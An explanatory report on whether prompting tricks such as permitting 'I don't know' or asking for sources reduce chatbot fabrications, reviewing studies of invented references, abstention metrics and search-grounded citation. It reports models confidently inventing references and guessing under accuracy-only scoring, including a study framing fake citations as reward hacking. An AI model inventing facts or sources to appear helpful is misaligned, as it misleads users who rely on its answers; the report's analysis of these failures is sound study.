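# Do popular prompting tricks reduce fabricated answers from AI chatbots?

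## What a fabricated answer is and what a prompt can change

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text one word (or piece of a word) at a time. They sometimes produce false statements in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones. Users share many tricks for preventing this. Most are a sentence or two in the prompt, the text that a user or an app developer gives the model. Examples include asking for sources or step-by-step reasoning, splitting the question up, and telling the model that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

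A fabrication is a specific claim or reference produced by the model that corresponds to nothing real. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The initials belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain.

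Fabricated answers are usually called hallucinations, but that term also covers other failures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". That definition includes ordinary mistakes about real things, such as giving Sydney as the capital of Australia. It also includes outdated facts, such as naming a minister who has left office since the training text was written, and citing a real article for a claim that the article does not make.

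These failures need different checks. A search of a library catalogue exposes an invented article within a minute, but if the article is real, somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim. Some cases are hard to classify. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a living person, the date and the person both exist, and only the connection between them is made up. Most tests of factual accuracy grade answers only as right or wrong, so their error figures mix fabrications with ordinary mistakes and outdated facts. Tests of invented references give clearer evidence on fabrication, because a checker can usually establish whether an article exists.

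The source of the answer also matters. In closed-book answering, the model uses only what it learned in training. Grounding ties the answer to text that a search retrieved or the user supplied. When told to "cite your sources", a closed-book model has to compose the reference from memory, while a grounded model can copy it from the text. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the supplied text contradicts that data.

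### Why models fabricate

In pretraining, the first stage of building a chatbot's model, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Nobody labels the sentences in that text true or false. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence were true.

Kalai and colleagues compare generating answers with a second task: deciding whether a proposed answer to a question is valid. Any language model can be used for this task by counting an answer as valid when the model assigns it a probability above a cut-off. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges validity. So whatever makes true and false answers hard to tell apart also makes false answers likely. A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays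 follow none, so a model is more likely to get them wrong.

The paper gives a minimum hallucination rate for patternless facts of that kind, which is roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in a pretrained model's training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, so the minimum for them is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

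The floor depends on facts that appear once in the training text, even though the model could presumably memorise those, because they indicate how many facts never appeared. This uses an old statistical estimate due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that occur in it only once, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the next bird will be of a species not in the notebook. The model has nothing to go on for facts that never appeared. The proof in the paper's supplement relies on this. Training cannot have depended on an answer that was absent from the training text, so one may treat that answer as if somebody picked it at random after training had finished. For a birthday, 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

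The floor applies to a calibrated model, which loosely means one whose probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. A correction that shrinks as the training text grows also lowers the floor. By the paper's formula, the main part of that correction is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and about half a point for a billion, so the floor matters only at large scale. It also describes the pretrained model, before the developer has trained it further to behave as an assistant. A finished chatbot can get below the floor by abstaining, which means declining to answer. OpenAI makes the same point against the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

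Models are notorious for inventing references, as Kalai and colleagues remark, even though a published article tends to appear in many places, such as a personal web page, a CV, a publication server and the reference lists of other articles. That repetition should make the floor on errors low, but the actual error rate can be much higher than the floor. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store references less reliably than a plain database of titles compiled from the same text, though they do not test this. If they are right, a model can garble a reference that appeared many times in its training data, and a user cannot assume that it is safe to ask about a well-known field.

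Further training reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues put part of the blame on scoring. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Answering "I don't know" then earns the same zero as a wrong answer. OpenAI again uses a birthday as an example. A model that guesses "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Over thousands of questions, the guessing model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

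The scoring argument is a weaker account of what happened than the pretraining argument. The authors prove that guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong grading and document how common such grading is, but they did not train models under two scoring rules and compare the results. Three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI, which makes some of the models in question. The argument still matters for prompting because it suggests that some fabrication is a habit of answering when unsure, which an instruction might change.

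### Three things a prompt can change

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word. In an example from Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the プrompt "The dog jumped over the" gives "fence" a probability of 0.77, "ledge" 0.12 and "blanket" 0.03. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities but not what the model learned in training.

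Changing a prompt can change the kind of claim the user requests. For example, it is easier to give the rough decade in which a mill closed than the exact date. A request for references makes the answer harder to get right because it adds authors, titles, journals and years, and the model can get each of them wrong.

A prompt can also change what the model writes before it answers. Each new word depends on all the text so far, including the model's own. The final answer therefore depends partly on any chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that the model writes first. "Think step by step" relies on this, as does decomposition, which means splitting a question into smaller ones, answering them separately and combining the results. The extra text may bring out something that the model learned but would have left out of a one-line reply, though it may also contain a false step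 that the answer then depends on.

Finally, a prompt can change how readily the model abstains. It can permit the model to say "I don't know", or it can set a confidence threshold and tell the model to abstain when its probability of being right is lower. In the *Nature* paper's experiment with stated penalties, four models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. But permission to abstain doesn't guarantee that a model will do so. The 2025 preprint of that paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes asking an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only "if you know". In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. This is only one question asked three times, but it shows how the trick can fail.

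None of this adds a fact that the model lacks. If the mill's closing date was not in the training text, or training left no usable trace of it, no wording will produce it except by luck. A user can paste in a local history that gives the date, but then the pasted text supplies the fact and the answer is no longer closed-book. When a closed-book question is outside the model's knowledge, the best a prompt can do is get the model to abstain or give a vaguer answer that happens to be true.

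### How to tell whether a prompt helped

Abstention is often the best available outcome, so accuracy alone is a poor guide and two more measures are necessary. The error rate is the percentage of all questions that the model answered wrongly, with abstentions counted as neither right nor wrong. The error share among answers is the percentage of wrong answers among only the questions it answered.

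In this invented example, a tester asks one model the same 100 questions twice, first with Prompt A, which contains only the question, and then with Prompt B, which adds that the model may say "I don't know".

| Invented example, 100 questions | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 25 |
| Abstentions | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Error rate | 45% | 25% |
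| Error share among answers | 47% (45 of 95) | 36% (25 of 70) |

Prompt B is 5 points worse on accuracy, but 20 points better on error rate and about 12 points better on error share among answers. Someone checking drug doses will want to keep it, even though someone who ranks prompts by accuracy would reject it. Prompt B gives up 5 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

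The error rate can also make a prompt look better than it is. If the model had chosen its 25 extra abstentions at random from the 95 questions it answered under Prompt A, it would have lost about 13 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The error rate would still have dropped from 45% to about 33%, even though the model had shown no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The error share among answers would have stayed at 47%. In the example it fell to 36%, which means the model abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. But the error share can also mislead, because a model that correctly answers one easy question and declines the other 99 has an error share of zero. A fair judgment of a trick therefore requires the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

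Real models show the same reversal. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and published the results in April 2026. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% of the questions and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, because it abstained on most of the rest. GPT-5-mini is far better for anyone worried about false answers, despite its lower accuracy. Even so, it was wrong on about 57% of the questions it answered, against 79% for o4-mini. OpenAI had published a similar comparison in September 2025, in which a GPT-5 mini model had an error rate of 26% and o4-mini had one of 75%, with o4-mini again slightly more accurate. OpenAI has since moved on to the GPT-6 family, so these figures illustrate the measures but are weak evidence about the chatbots now on sale.

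Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained works well for short questions, but poorly for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1931, but check" or a page-long answer with nine true claims and one made-up one. Studies of longer answers have to count claims one by one.

### Who recommends the tricks

Much of the popular advice resembles advice in the AI companies' own guides. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, as of November 2026, tells users of Claude to give the model explicit permission to admit uncertainty, which it says "can drastically reduce false information". It also recommends extracting word-for-word quotations from long documents before starting the task, finding a supporting quotation for every claim, and running the same prompt several times to look for inconsistencies (Kalai and colleagues tested a two-answer version of the last technique). The page gives no measurements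 of how well any of these techniques work.

OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) supplies an instruction for the model never to fabricate exact figures or external references when uncertain, and suggests a short self-check for legal, financial and safety-sensitive answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to specify which claims need support and what the model should do when evidence is missing. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, but not invented facts or citations.

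OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against telling its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, to "think step by step." These models are trained to produce a chain of thought without being asked, and the guide says the instruction is unnecessary and can sometimes make the results worse. Google recommends breaking complex prompts into simpler parts, mainly to manage complexity, and gives ordinary users much the same tip in its training material. Its guide for Gemini 3 adds a check that the information exists before the model answers, but Google Cloud cautions that a blanket "do not guess" instruction can make the model fail at simple arithmetic or logic.

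The guides recommend citations for answers based on source text, a condition users tend to leave out when they pass the advice on. Anthropic's examples all supply documents for the model to quote, and OpenAI's citation rules are for answers based on retrieved or supplied text. For closed-book questions, which the model answers without such text, the companies have at times come close to saying the opposite. In June 2023, Downes (2023), in *OpenAI API*, quoted an OpenAI guide warning that its models can confidently invent answers, especially on obscure topics and when users ask for citations and web addresses.

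## Asking for references from memory

For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write short papers on 42 subjects, including the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt, used in the first week of April 2023, told the chatbot to act as an academic researcher and include at least five scholarly sources. Walters and Wilder then looked for all 636 references in library catalogues, databases and the journals' websites. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 had fabricated 18% of its 414. Both models are now outdated, but later studies still use the two figures as a starting point.

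The test was generous, since a reference counted as real if its title and authors came close to those of an existing work, even if the journal or year was wrong. Substantive errors in details like these appeared in 43% of GPT-3.5's real references and 24% of GPT-4's.

The formatting did not distinguish the invented references from the real ones. Both followed APA style, the author-date format common in the social sciences, and both had the same kinds of small errors, such as misplaced capital letters. About 98% of the invented articles were attributed to real journals. Only one of the 84 papers included a warning that its bibliography entries were samples and not actual sources.

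### How a model composes a reference

A closed-book model can't look references up, so it composes them word by word, like any other text. It learns the layout easily because training text contains huge numbers of reference lists, and most give the same items in much the same order: authors, year, title, journal, volume, pages. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, the format is a pattern, like spelling, but a particular article's volume number, like a birthday, follows no pattern. The model usually writes a volume number where one belongs, whether or not it has learned the right one.

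In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) describes asking GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model cited a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. At least two of the surnames come from one real study, the start of the title from another, and the journal's name from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers are made up.

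The parts look right together because each one narrows the likely choices for the next. A marketing topic makes the surnames of marketing researchers likely, and a title about customer data makes a marketing journal likely. But no step checks that the parts come from the same paper.

Niimi then had GPT-4.1 produce 100 references on twenty computer-science topics and checked them by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The model reproduced the details of real papers more accurately when those papers had more citations (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi uses citation count as a rough stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text.

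Titles and first authors became more accurate fairly early as a paper's citation count rose, but co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers stayed erratic throughout, and the accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that blogs and lectures tend to mention a paper by its title and first author, while the remaining details rarely appear outside reference lists. For the year, the model may estimate when research on the topic was busiest.

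Niimi estimates that recall becomes nearly word-perfect once a paper has about 1,200 citations, but that is not a safe threshold. The 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, a method for letting models look things up, had more than 12,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 still got its year, journal, volume, page numbers and last author wrong.

Author lists are a weak point in other models too. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine fairly small models that anyone can download. When the prompt asked for fifteen references, no model got the authors right more than 14% of the time, and the best model got every field right in only 8% of its references. Asking for APA, MLA, Chicago or one of five other styles made no measurable difference. Chen and colleagues also trained simple detectors to recognise errors using one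 model's internal activity. A detector trained on one field did little better than chance on the others, which suggests that title errors and author errors arise separately inside the model.

A fabricated reference can include a working link. Most modern articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to the article online. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025. They contained 35 fabricated references. Of these, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to a real article on an unrelated subject. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini also gave wrong DOIs for real papers. Some were wrong only in the last digit and so led to a different paper. Readers who follow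 a link therefore have to check that the article's title matches the reference.

### Whether the request causes the fabrication

Naser (March 2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, argues that asking models for references leads them to fabricate citations. The study tested ten models on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Software checked 69,557 references against three scholarly databases, and the share it could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Naser had the models explain the same topics without asking for references, none of the 3,030 explanations contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic".

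The control does not support that conclusion, because its prompt included the instruction "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The models complied all 3,030 times, but that is no evidence about what they do when nobody mentions references.

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, made a fairer comparison. On 20 August 2025 they asked nine chatbots six questions about surgery, with and without "Please provide references" added. Four chatbots (ChatGPT-5, Grok 3 and two versions of DeepSeek) gave no references until asked. Those four then produced all the hallucinated references in the study, which counted irrelevant references as hallucinated. Their rates ranged from about 2% for ChatGPT-5 to 34% for Grok 3. The other five cited sources in almost every answer without being asked, and gave no hallucinated references under either prompt. They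 included two products from Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, so part of the difference is probably due to searching rather than relying on memory.

The four chatbots that cited only on request had no references to fabricate until they were asked, so asking did lead to fabricated references. This doesn't show that their answers were more accurate without references, because neither Naser nor Sidhu and colleagues compared the factual accuracy of answers with and without them. An explanation of gallbladder surgery can contain an invented complication rate whether or not a reference follows it. Leaving out the reference removes one possible fabrication, but it also removes the part of the answer that is easiest to check.

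*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered experiment from November 2026, compared a prompt containing a cue to cite with a control prompt of the same length. On questions for which no correct reference exists, the fabrication rate was 60.75% with the cue and 68.08% with the control. The rate was lower with the cue only on these questions, and the paper draws no conclusion from that difference. Still, the control result shows that fabrication can be common without a cue to cite.

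### Near misses and missing papers

Naser's percentages can include real papers cited with errors, so they are not strictly fabrication rates. The software scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. A real paper cited with a perfect title but the wrong year and no correct author scores 60, so it counts as hallucinated.

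Most of the references counted as hallucinated (58.3%) scored between 65 and 79, just below the cutoff. A second model with web search checked 75 references from that range and judged 71 of them to be real. Only 6.0% of the references counted as hallucinated did not detectably resemble any indexed publication.

Moving the cut-off to 65 lowers the range of rates across the ten models from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%, and the rate for all references together from 41.7% to 17.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 drops from 56.8% to 22.8% and is no longer the worst of the ten. The strict figures are useful to someone who wants a reference that is right in every detail, but they are a poor guide to how often a model invents a paper.

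When the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, 74.1% of references failed the strict match, compared with 55.0% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" work. These two kinds of request cannot make up the whole sample, because both figures are higher than the 41.7% for all references. Naser also ran a task in which the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt, so the 74.1% and 55.0% presumably cover only references recalled from memory, although Naser does not say so.

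If that reading is correct, the overall rates mix recalling papers with choosing them from a list, which is grounded and much easier. The rates would then understate how often references recalled from memory fail the strict match. The strict match, however, overstates how many of those failures are inventions. Readers cannot correct for both problems using the published totals.

### Results for models released in 2026

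Topaz, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models in April and July 2026 for *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a fabrication the team had previously identified. A model could still succeed on these, because any real paper counted, whether or not it supported the passage.

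Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the team could not find in any of four indexes. Another 30.9% named a real paper with a working identifier, 12.0% named a real paper without one, and the model declined in 1.7%. The five models released in 2026 did better, but they fabricated a paper in 35.3% of their responses and got every field right in 31.8%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all requests, but it declined 52.1% of them, saying it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, fabricated 13.0% and rarely declined, so its references were more likely to name a real paper. A user who wants the fewest fake papers would prefer Opus 4.8, but one who checks every reference anyway would get more real papers from Sonnet 4.5. The two models differ in many other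 ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining.

Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 76.6% of its responses, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 at 77.6%. But Sonnet 4.5 listed the right authors in only 28.7% of those responses, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. The usual error, across all the models, was to give the correct first author and then invent the co-authors. Opus 4.6 got every field right most often, in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 at 48.1%.

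The models got the journal and the year each right for more than 95% of the real papers with working identifiers. These figures aren't directly comparable with Niimi's findings, which seem to contradict them. Topaz and colleagues counted only papers that the models remembered well enough to supply a correct identifier, while Niimi's analysis of fields covered only references that contained an error.

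The newest model in the test came out in May 2026, so the results don't directly cover later releases. The 26 models ranged from leading commercial ones to very small ones such as Ministral 3B, which fabricated 98.4% of its references. An average over such a mix doesn't show how often any one person's chatbot fabricates references.

### Why similar models get such different rates

In *GhostCite*, published in February 2026, Xu, Qiu and colleagues benchmarked 13 models across 40 fields of computer science. Of the 331,809 references their software could read, half were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. For GPT-5 it was 50.92% overall and 42.54% in the half of the runs that had web search and chain of thought switched off. That setting made no consistent difference across models.

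Other tests of GPT-5 produced very different results. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found 195 fabrications among 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, a rate of 7.13%, and Sidhu and colleagues found a rate of about 2%.

The prompt is part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues told the models that they must provide an exact number of "realistic and credible" references and must not return an empty list. A model that followed those instructions could not abstain, and "realistic" describes a good fake as well as a real paper. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate for ordinary use. The orthopaedic study used the ordinary ChatGPT service, which may have been able to search the web.

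The rule for counting a reference as real matters as well. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, Naser compared titles, authors and years, and Topaz and colleagues also required a working identifier before they called a reference verifiable. Two models appear in all three studies:

| Share of references or responses that failed | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Naser, strict match | 28.9% | 33.5% |
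| Naser, looser match | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, search off | 14.7% | 44.2% |
| Topaz and colleagues, no real paper with a working identifier | 54.6% | 63.5% |

Even the ranking of the two models differs between studies. Llama 4 Maverick is slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 by Naser's looser matching standard but three times worse in Xu and colleagues' test, which covered only computer science. Naser's figures also include the references that models picked from a list, and the Topaz figures include the few requests that a model declined.

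*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that rates of fabricated references range from 18% to 95%. It describes the same obstacle to comparing them, which is that studies obtain references in different ways, check anywhere from three to more than seven fields, and define a hallucination differently. Comparisons between models or prompts are therefore most meaningful within a single study.

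### Requests that make fabrication more likely

Asking for recent papers, a common way to improve a reading list, can make the list much worse when a chatbot writes it from memory. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (March 2026), Zhao, Tang and Qian put 144 questions to four models, asking for a paragraph with five references each time. They repeated each question with a strict window of publication years, usually about five years long and always ending in 2025. In other versions, they asked for a survey of the topic with eight references, told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, or combined all three conditions.

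| References that software could verify | Plain request | Year window | Survey | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Claude Sonnet followed the instruction about dates, with only 1.5% of its references falling outside the window. But the share that the software could verify had fallen by more than two thirds. A user who checked only the dates and layout would have missed this, because the model still supplied five neatly formatted references per answer.

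Some of the unverified references were real. The software labelled a reference "fabricated" if it found no close match and "unresolved" if it found a partial one, and the unresolved group was often the largest. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and four were real, while the other 15 remained unclear. The window also raised the share labelled fabricated, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet, so incomplete databases don't fully explain the extra failures.

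Recent papers are hard for a model to recall from memory because few other works have mentioned them yet, and some appeared after its training data ended. In Naser's comparison, all ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for seminal work. Xu and colleagues found that 27.61% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. This difference is harder to interpret because the models supplied the dates. If a model tends to put recent years on papers it invents, the invalid rate for those years will rise even if the user never asked for recent work.

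The survey request raised Claude Sonnet's share of verifiable references to 47.5%, possibly because the model's training had covered enough real papers to fill a broad overview, but it cut Qwen's from 9.0% to 2.0%. The line about memorised documents had little effect.

Asking for more references can also reduce the share that are correct. Chen and colleagues found that all nine models got a smaller share of references completely right when asked for fifteen than when asked for five. For Mistral Small, the share fell from 5.0% to 1.9%. The first two references in each list were the most accurate. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. The two results are compatible because most of the decline that Chen and colleagues saw came between five and ten.

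Chatbots are more likely to fabricate references on obscure subjects than on famous ones. In Linardon's test of GPT-4o, the model fabricated 6% of its references on major depression (4 of 68), 28% on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48), which is less widely known and less studied. For each disorder, Linardon requested a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments. On binge eating disorder, 46% of the references in the specialised review were fabricated, against 17% in the general one. On body dysmorphic disorder, the general review had the higher rate, and across all three disorders the difference was too small to rule out chance. GPT-4o wrote only one review of each type per disorder, so a single bad answer could have changed these figures substantially.

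Larger studies also find wide gaps between subjects. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the share of invalid references ranged from 28.80% in computational linguistics to 80.19% in digital libraries. Naser's strict rates ranged from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes more of its work in subscription journals.

### Adding "cite only real papers"

Users often try to prevent fake references by telling the chatbot not to invent them. *Ten simple rules to leverage large language models for getting grants* passes on a typical instruction: "Avoid inventing sources, and if uncertain, acknowledge so." The article still advises checking every reference. It reports that the free version of ChatGPT, when asked for sources on grant writing, gave a fake one with a DOI that led to a paper on the development of a worm.

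Naser's prompt for recalling papers from memory already included the instruction "Only cite papers you are confident exist," followed by a request for at least eight. If the 74.1% and 55.0% failure rates do cover recall from memory, they were measured with that instruction in place. Niimi's prompt included an instruction to leave a field empty if unsure, but GPT-4.1 still produced 17 papers that matched nothing. So such instructions don't stop all fabrication. They might have prevented some, but neither study ran the same request without them.

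Controlled tests of the instruction "cite only real papers" on its own are hard to find. *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care* compared a plain prompt with a structured one and found fabricated references in 17.4% of ChatGPT's responses to the plain prompt and 11.8% of its responses to the structured one. The study did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. The structured prompt also led to more references to scientific articles and fewer to institutional websites.

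The best result comes from a case where the model did not have to rely on memory. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a writing system that forbids fabrication, gives the model four real papers and restricts it to those. If none of them supports a required point, the model must insert a placeholder. Under these rules, two models produced 168 distinct references, none of them fabricated. Supplying the permitted papers is a form of grounding, and it may explain most of the result.

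*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* comes closest to a direct test for answers given from memory. When one of its prompts allowed the model to abstain, fabrication fell for every type of question, including questions with no correct reference. Unlike an order to cite only real papers, permission to abstain gives the model an acceptable answer when it has no reference to offer.

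## Asking for sources when the model can search or has been given a text

A model with web search can copy a reference from a publisher's page or a library database instead of composing one from memory, but it still often gets details wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. The study sampled 931 real papers in March 2026, gave each model the title and first author, and asked for the BibTeX entry, which stores a reference as labelled fields such as author, year and pages.

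The models ran a search for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right and fabricated 1.8%, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The most common error was omitting a field, usually the issue number or the DOI, which does less harm than making one up.

Every prompt in this study named a real paper, so the results give little evidence about whether search stops models from inventing papers. The study also doesn't cover whether a cited paper supports the sentence it follows. Inventing a paper, getting its details wrong and citing it for a claim it doesn't support are different errors that need separate tests, and search reduces some of them far more than others.

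### From the question to the link

The model, or the software around it, first turns the user's question into search terms. Sometimes the model doesn't search at all. In the BibTeX study, GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the most-cited papers.

A search engine then returns a list of pages, each with a short excerpt. The right page may be missing, particularly if it is new. GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is October 2024, so it is unlikely to have memorised either group. According to the study, the 2026 score was lower because search engines had not yet indexed many of the newer papers.

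Next, the model can open the pages or rely on the excerpts. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) logged which pages two models opened while each wrote 65 research reports. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited (95 of 496), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% (34 of 1,458). Luna's excerpts had a median length of 585 characters, about the size of a short paragraph. If a caveat to a page's main finding appeared further down, the model may never have received it.

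The model then writes its answer with the retrieved text as part of its input, so it is likely to copy from that text. But it can still produce a volume number from its training instead.

Finally, the product attaches a link. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how AI search tools distribute citations, used rules modelled on commercial products. Each retrieved page has an ID. The model must put an ID after every factual sentence and may use only the IDs it has been given. Software can then replace each ID with the page's stored address and reject any ID that isn't on the list, which makes it very hard for an invented link to get through. The model can still put a real page's ID after a sentence that the page doesn't support.

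### Whether the source exists

Search removes most invented links. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that models without web access gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4 with search invented none. The other models tested, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro, have long since been replaced, but search tools still return addresses of pages that exist, which explains the difference.

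Xu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their benchmark of 13 models, the average share of invalid references was 52.65% with search off and 54.78% with it on. Nine of the models changed by less than one percentage point. The share rose from 42.54% to 58.97% for GPT-5 and by almost 19 points for a small ByteDance model, but fell by nearly 8 points for Baidu's ERNIE.

This is weak evidence about search, because the setting that turned on search also turned on chain-of-thought prompting. Xu and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models, and they warn that its settings may not activate each company's own search tools. The prompt also asked for references "based on your knowledge" of the field, which could encourage models to answer from memory. The appendix compares error rates under the two settings, but that comparison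 doesn't establish that any model ran a search. Error rates barely changed for nine of the 13 models, as one would expect if most models rarely searched.

### Whether the details are right

Search does less for the details of a reference. The BibTeX study compared famous papers, little-cited ones and papers from 2025 and 2026:

| Search switched on | Famous papers | Little-cited papers | Recent papers |
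|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fields right | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fields right | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fields right | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, whole entry right | 60.3% | 42.7% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole entry right | 68.2% | 49.0% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, whole entry right | 64.1% | 49.6% | 39.3% |

Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93.2% for famous papers to 41.4% for recent ones. The scoring for authors was lenient, because the study checked only the first author's surname, which the prompt had supplied. When it required every surname to match, accuracy on authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

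The study concludes that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. It describes a common pattern in which a model finds the right paper and then reconstructs the entry from memory. That may well happen, but the companies' search tools don't show where each field came from, as the study acknowledges in a footnote. The gap between famous and recent papers would also appear if search engines had better records of famous papers. GPT-5's drop between 2025 and 2026 supports this explanation, since memory can't account for it.

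There is better evidence that copying works better than rewriting. In a second stage, an ordinary program fetched each paper's record from bibliographic databases, and the model revised its entry against that record. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the models introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. That figure was 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude had to search, call the program and write the entry in a single step. The program drew on the same service that supplied much of the answer key, which could inflate the result, but the gain was larger in the three research areas where the study had also consulted independent databases.

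In an earlier test by Stefan Szeider, summarised in the BibTeX study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer-science papers from deliberately vague descriptions. With web search alone, 28.2% of its entries were perfect. When it could select a database record and have it exported unchanged, rather than write the entry itself, 82.7% were perfect. A user who has already found a paper will therefore usually do better to export the reference from the publisher or a database than to have a chatbot write it.

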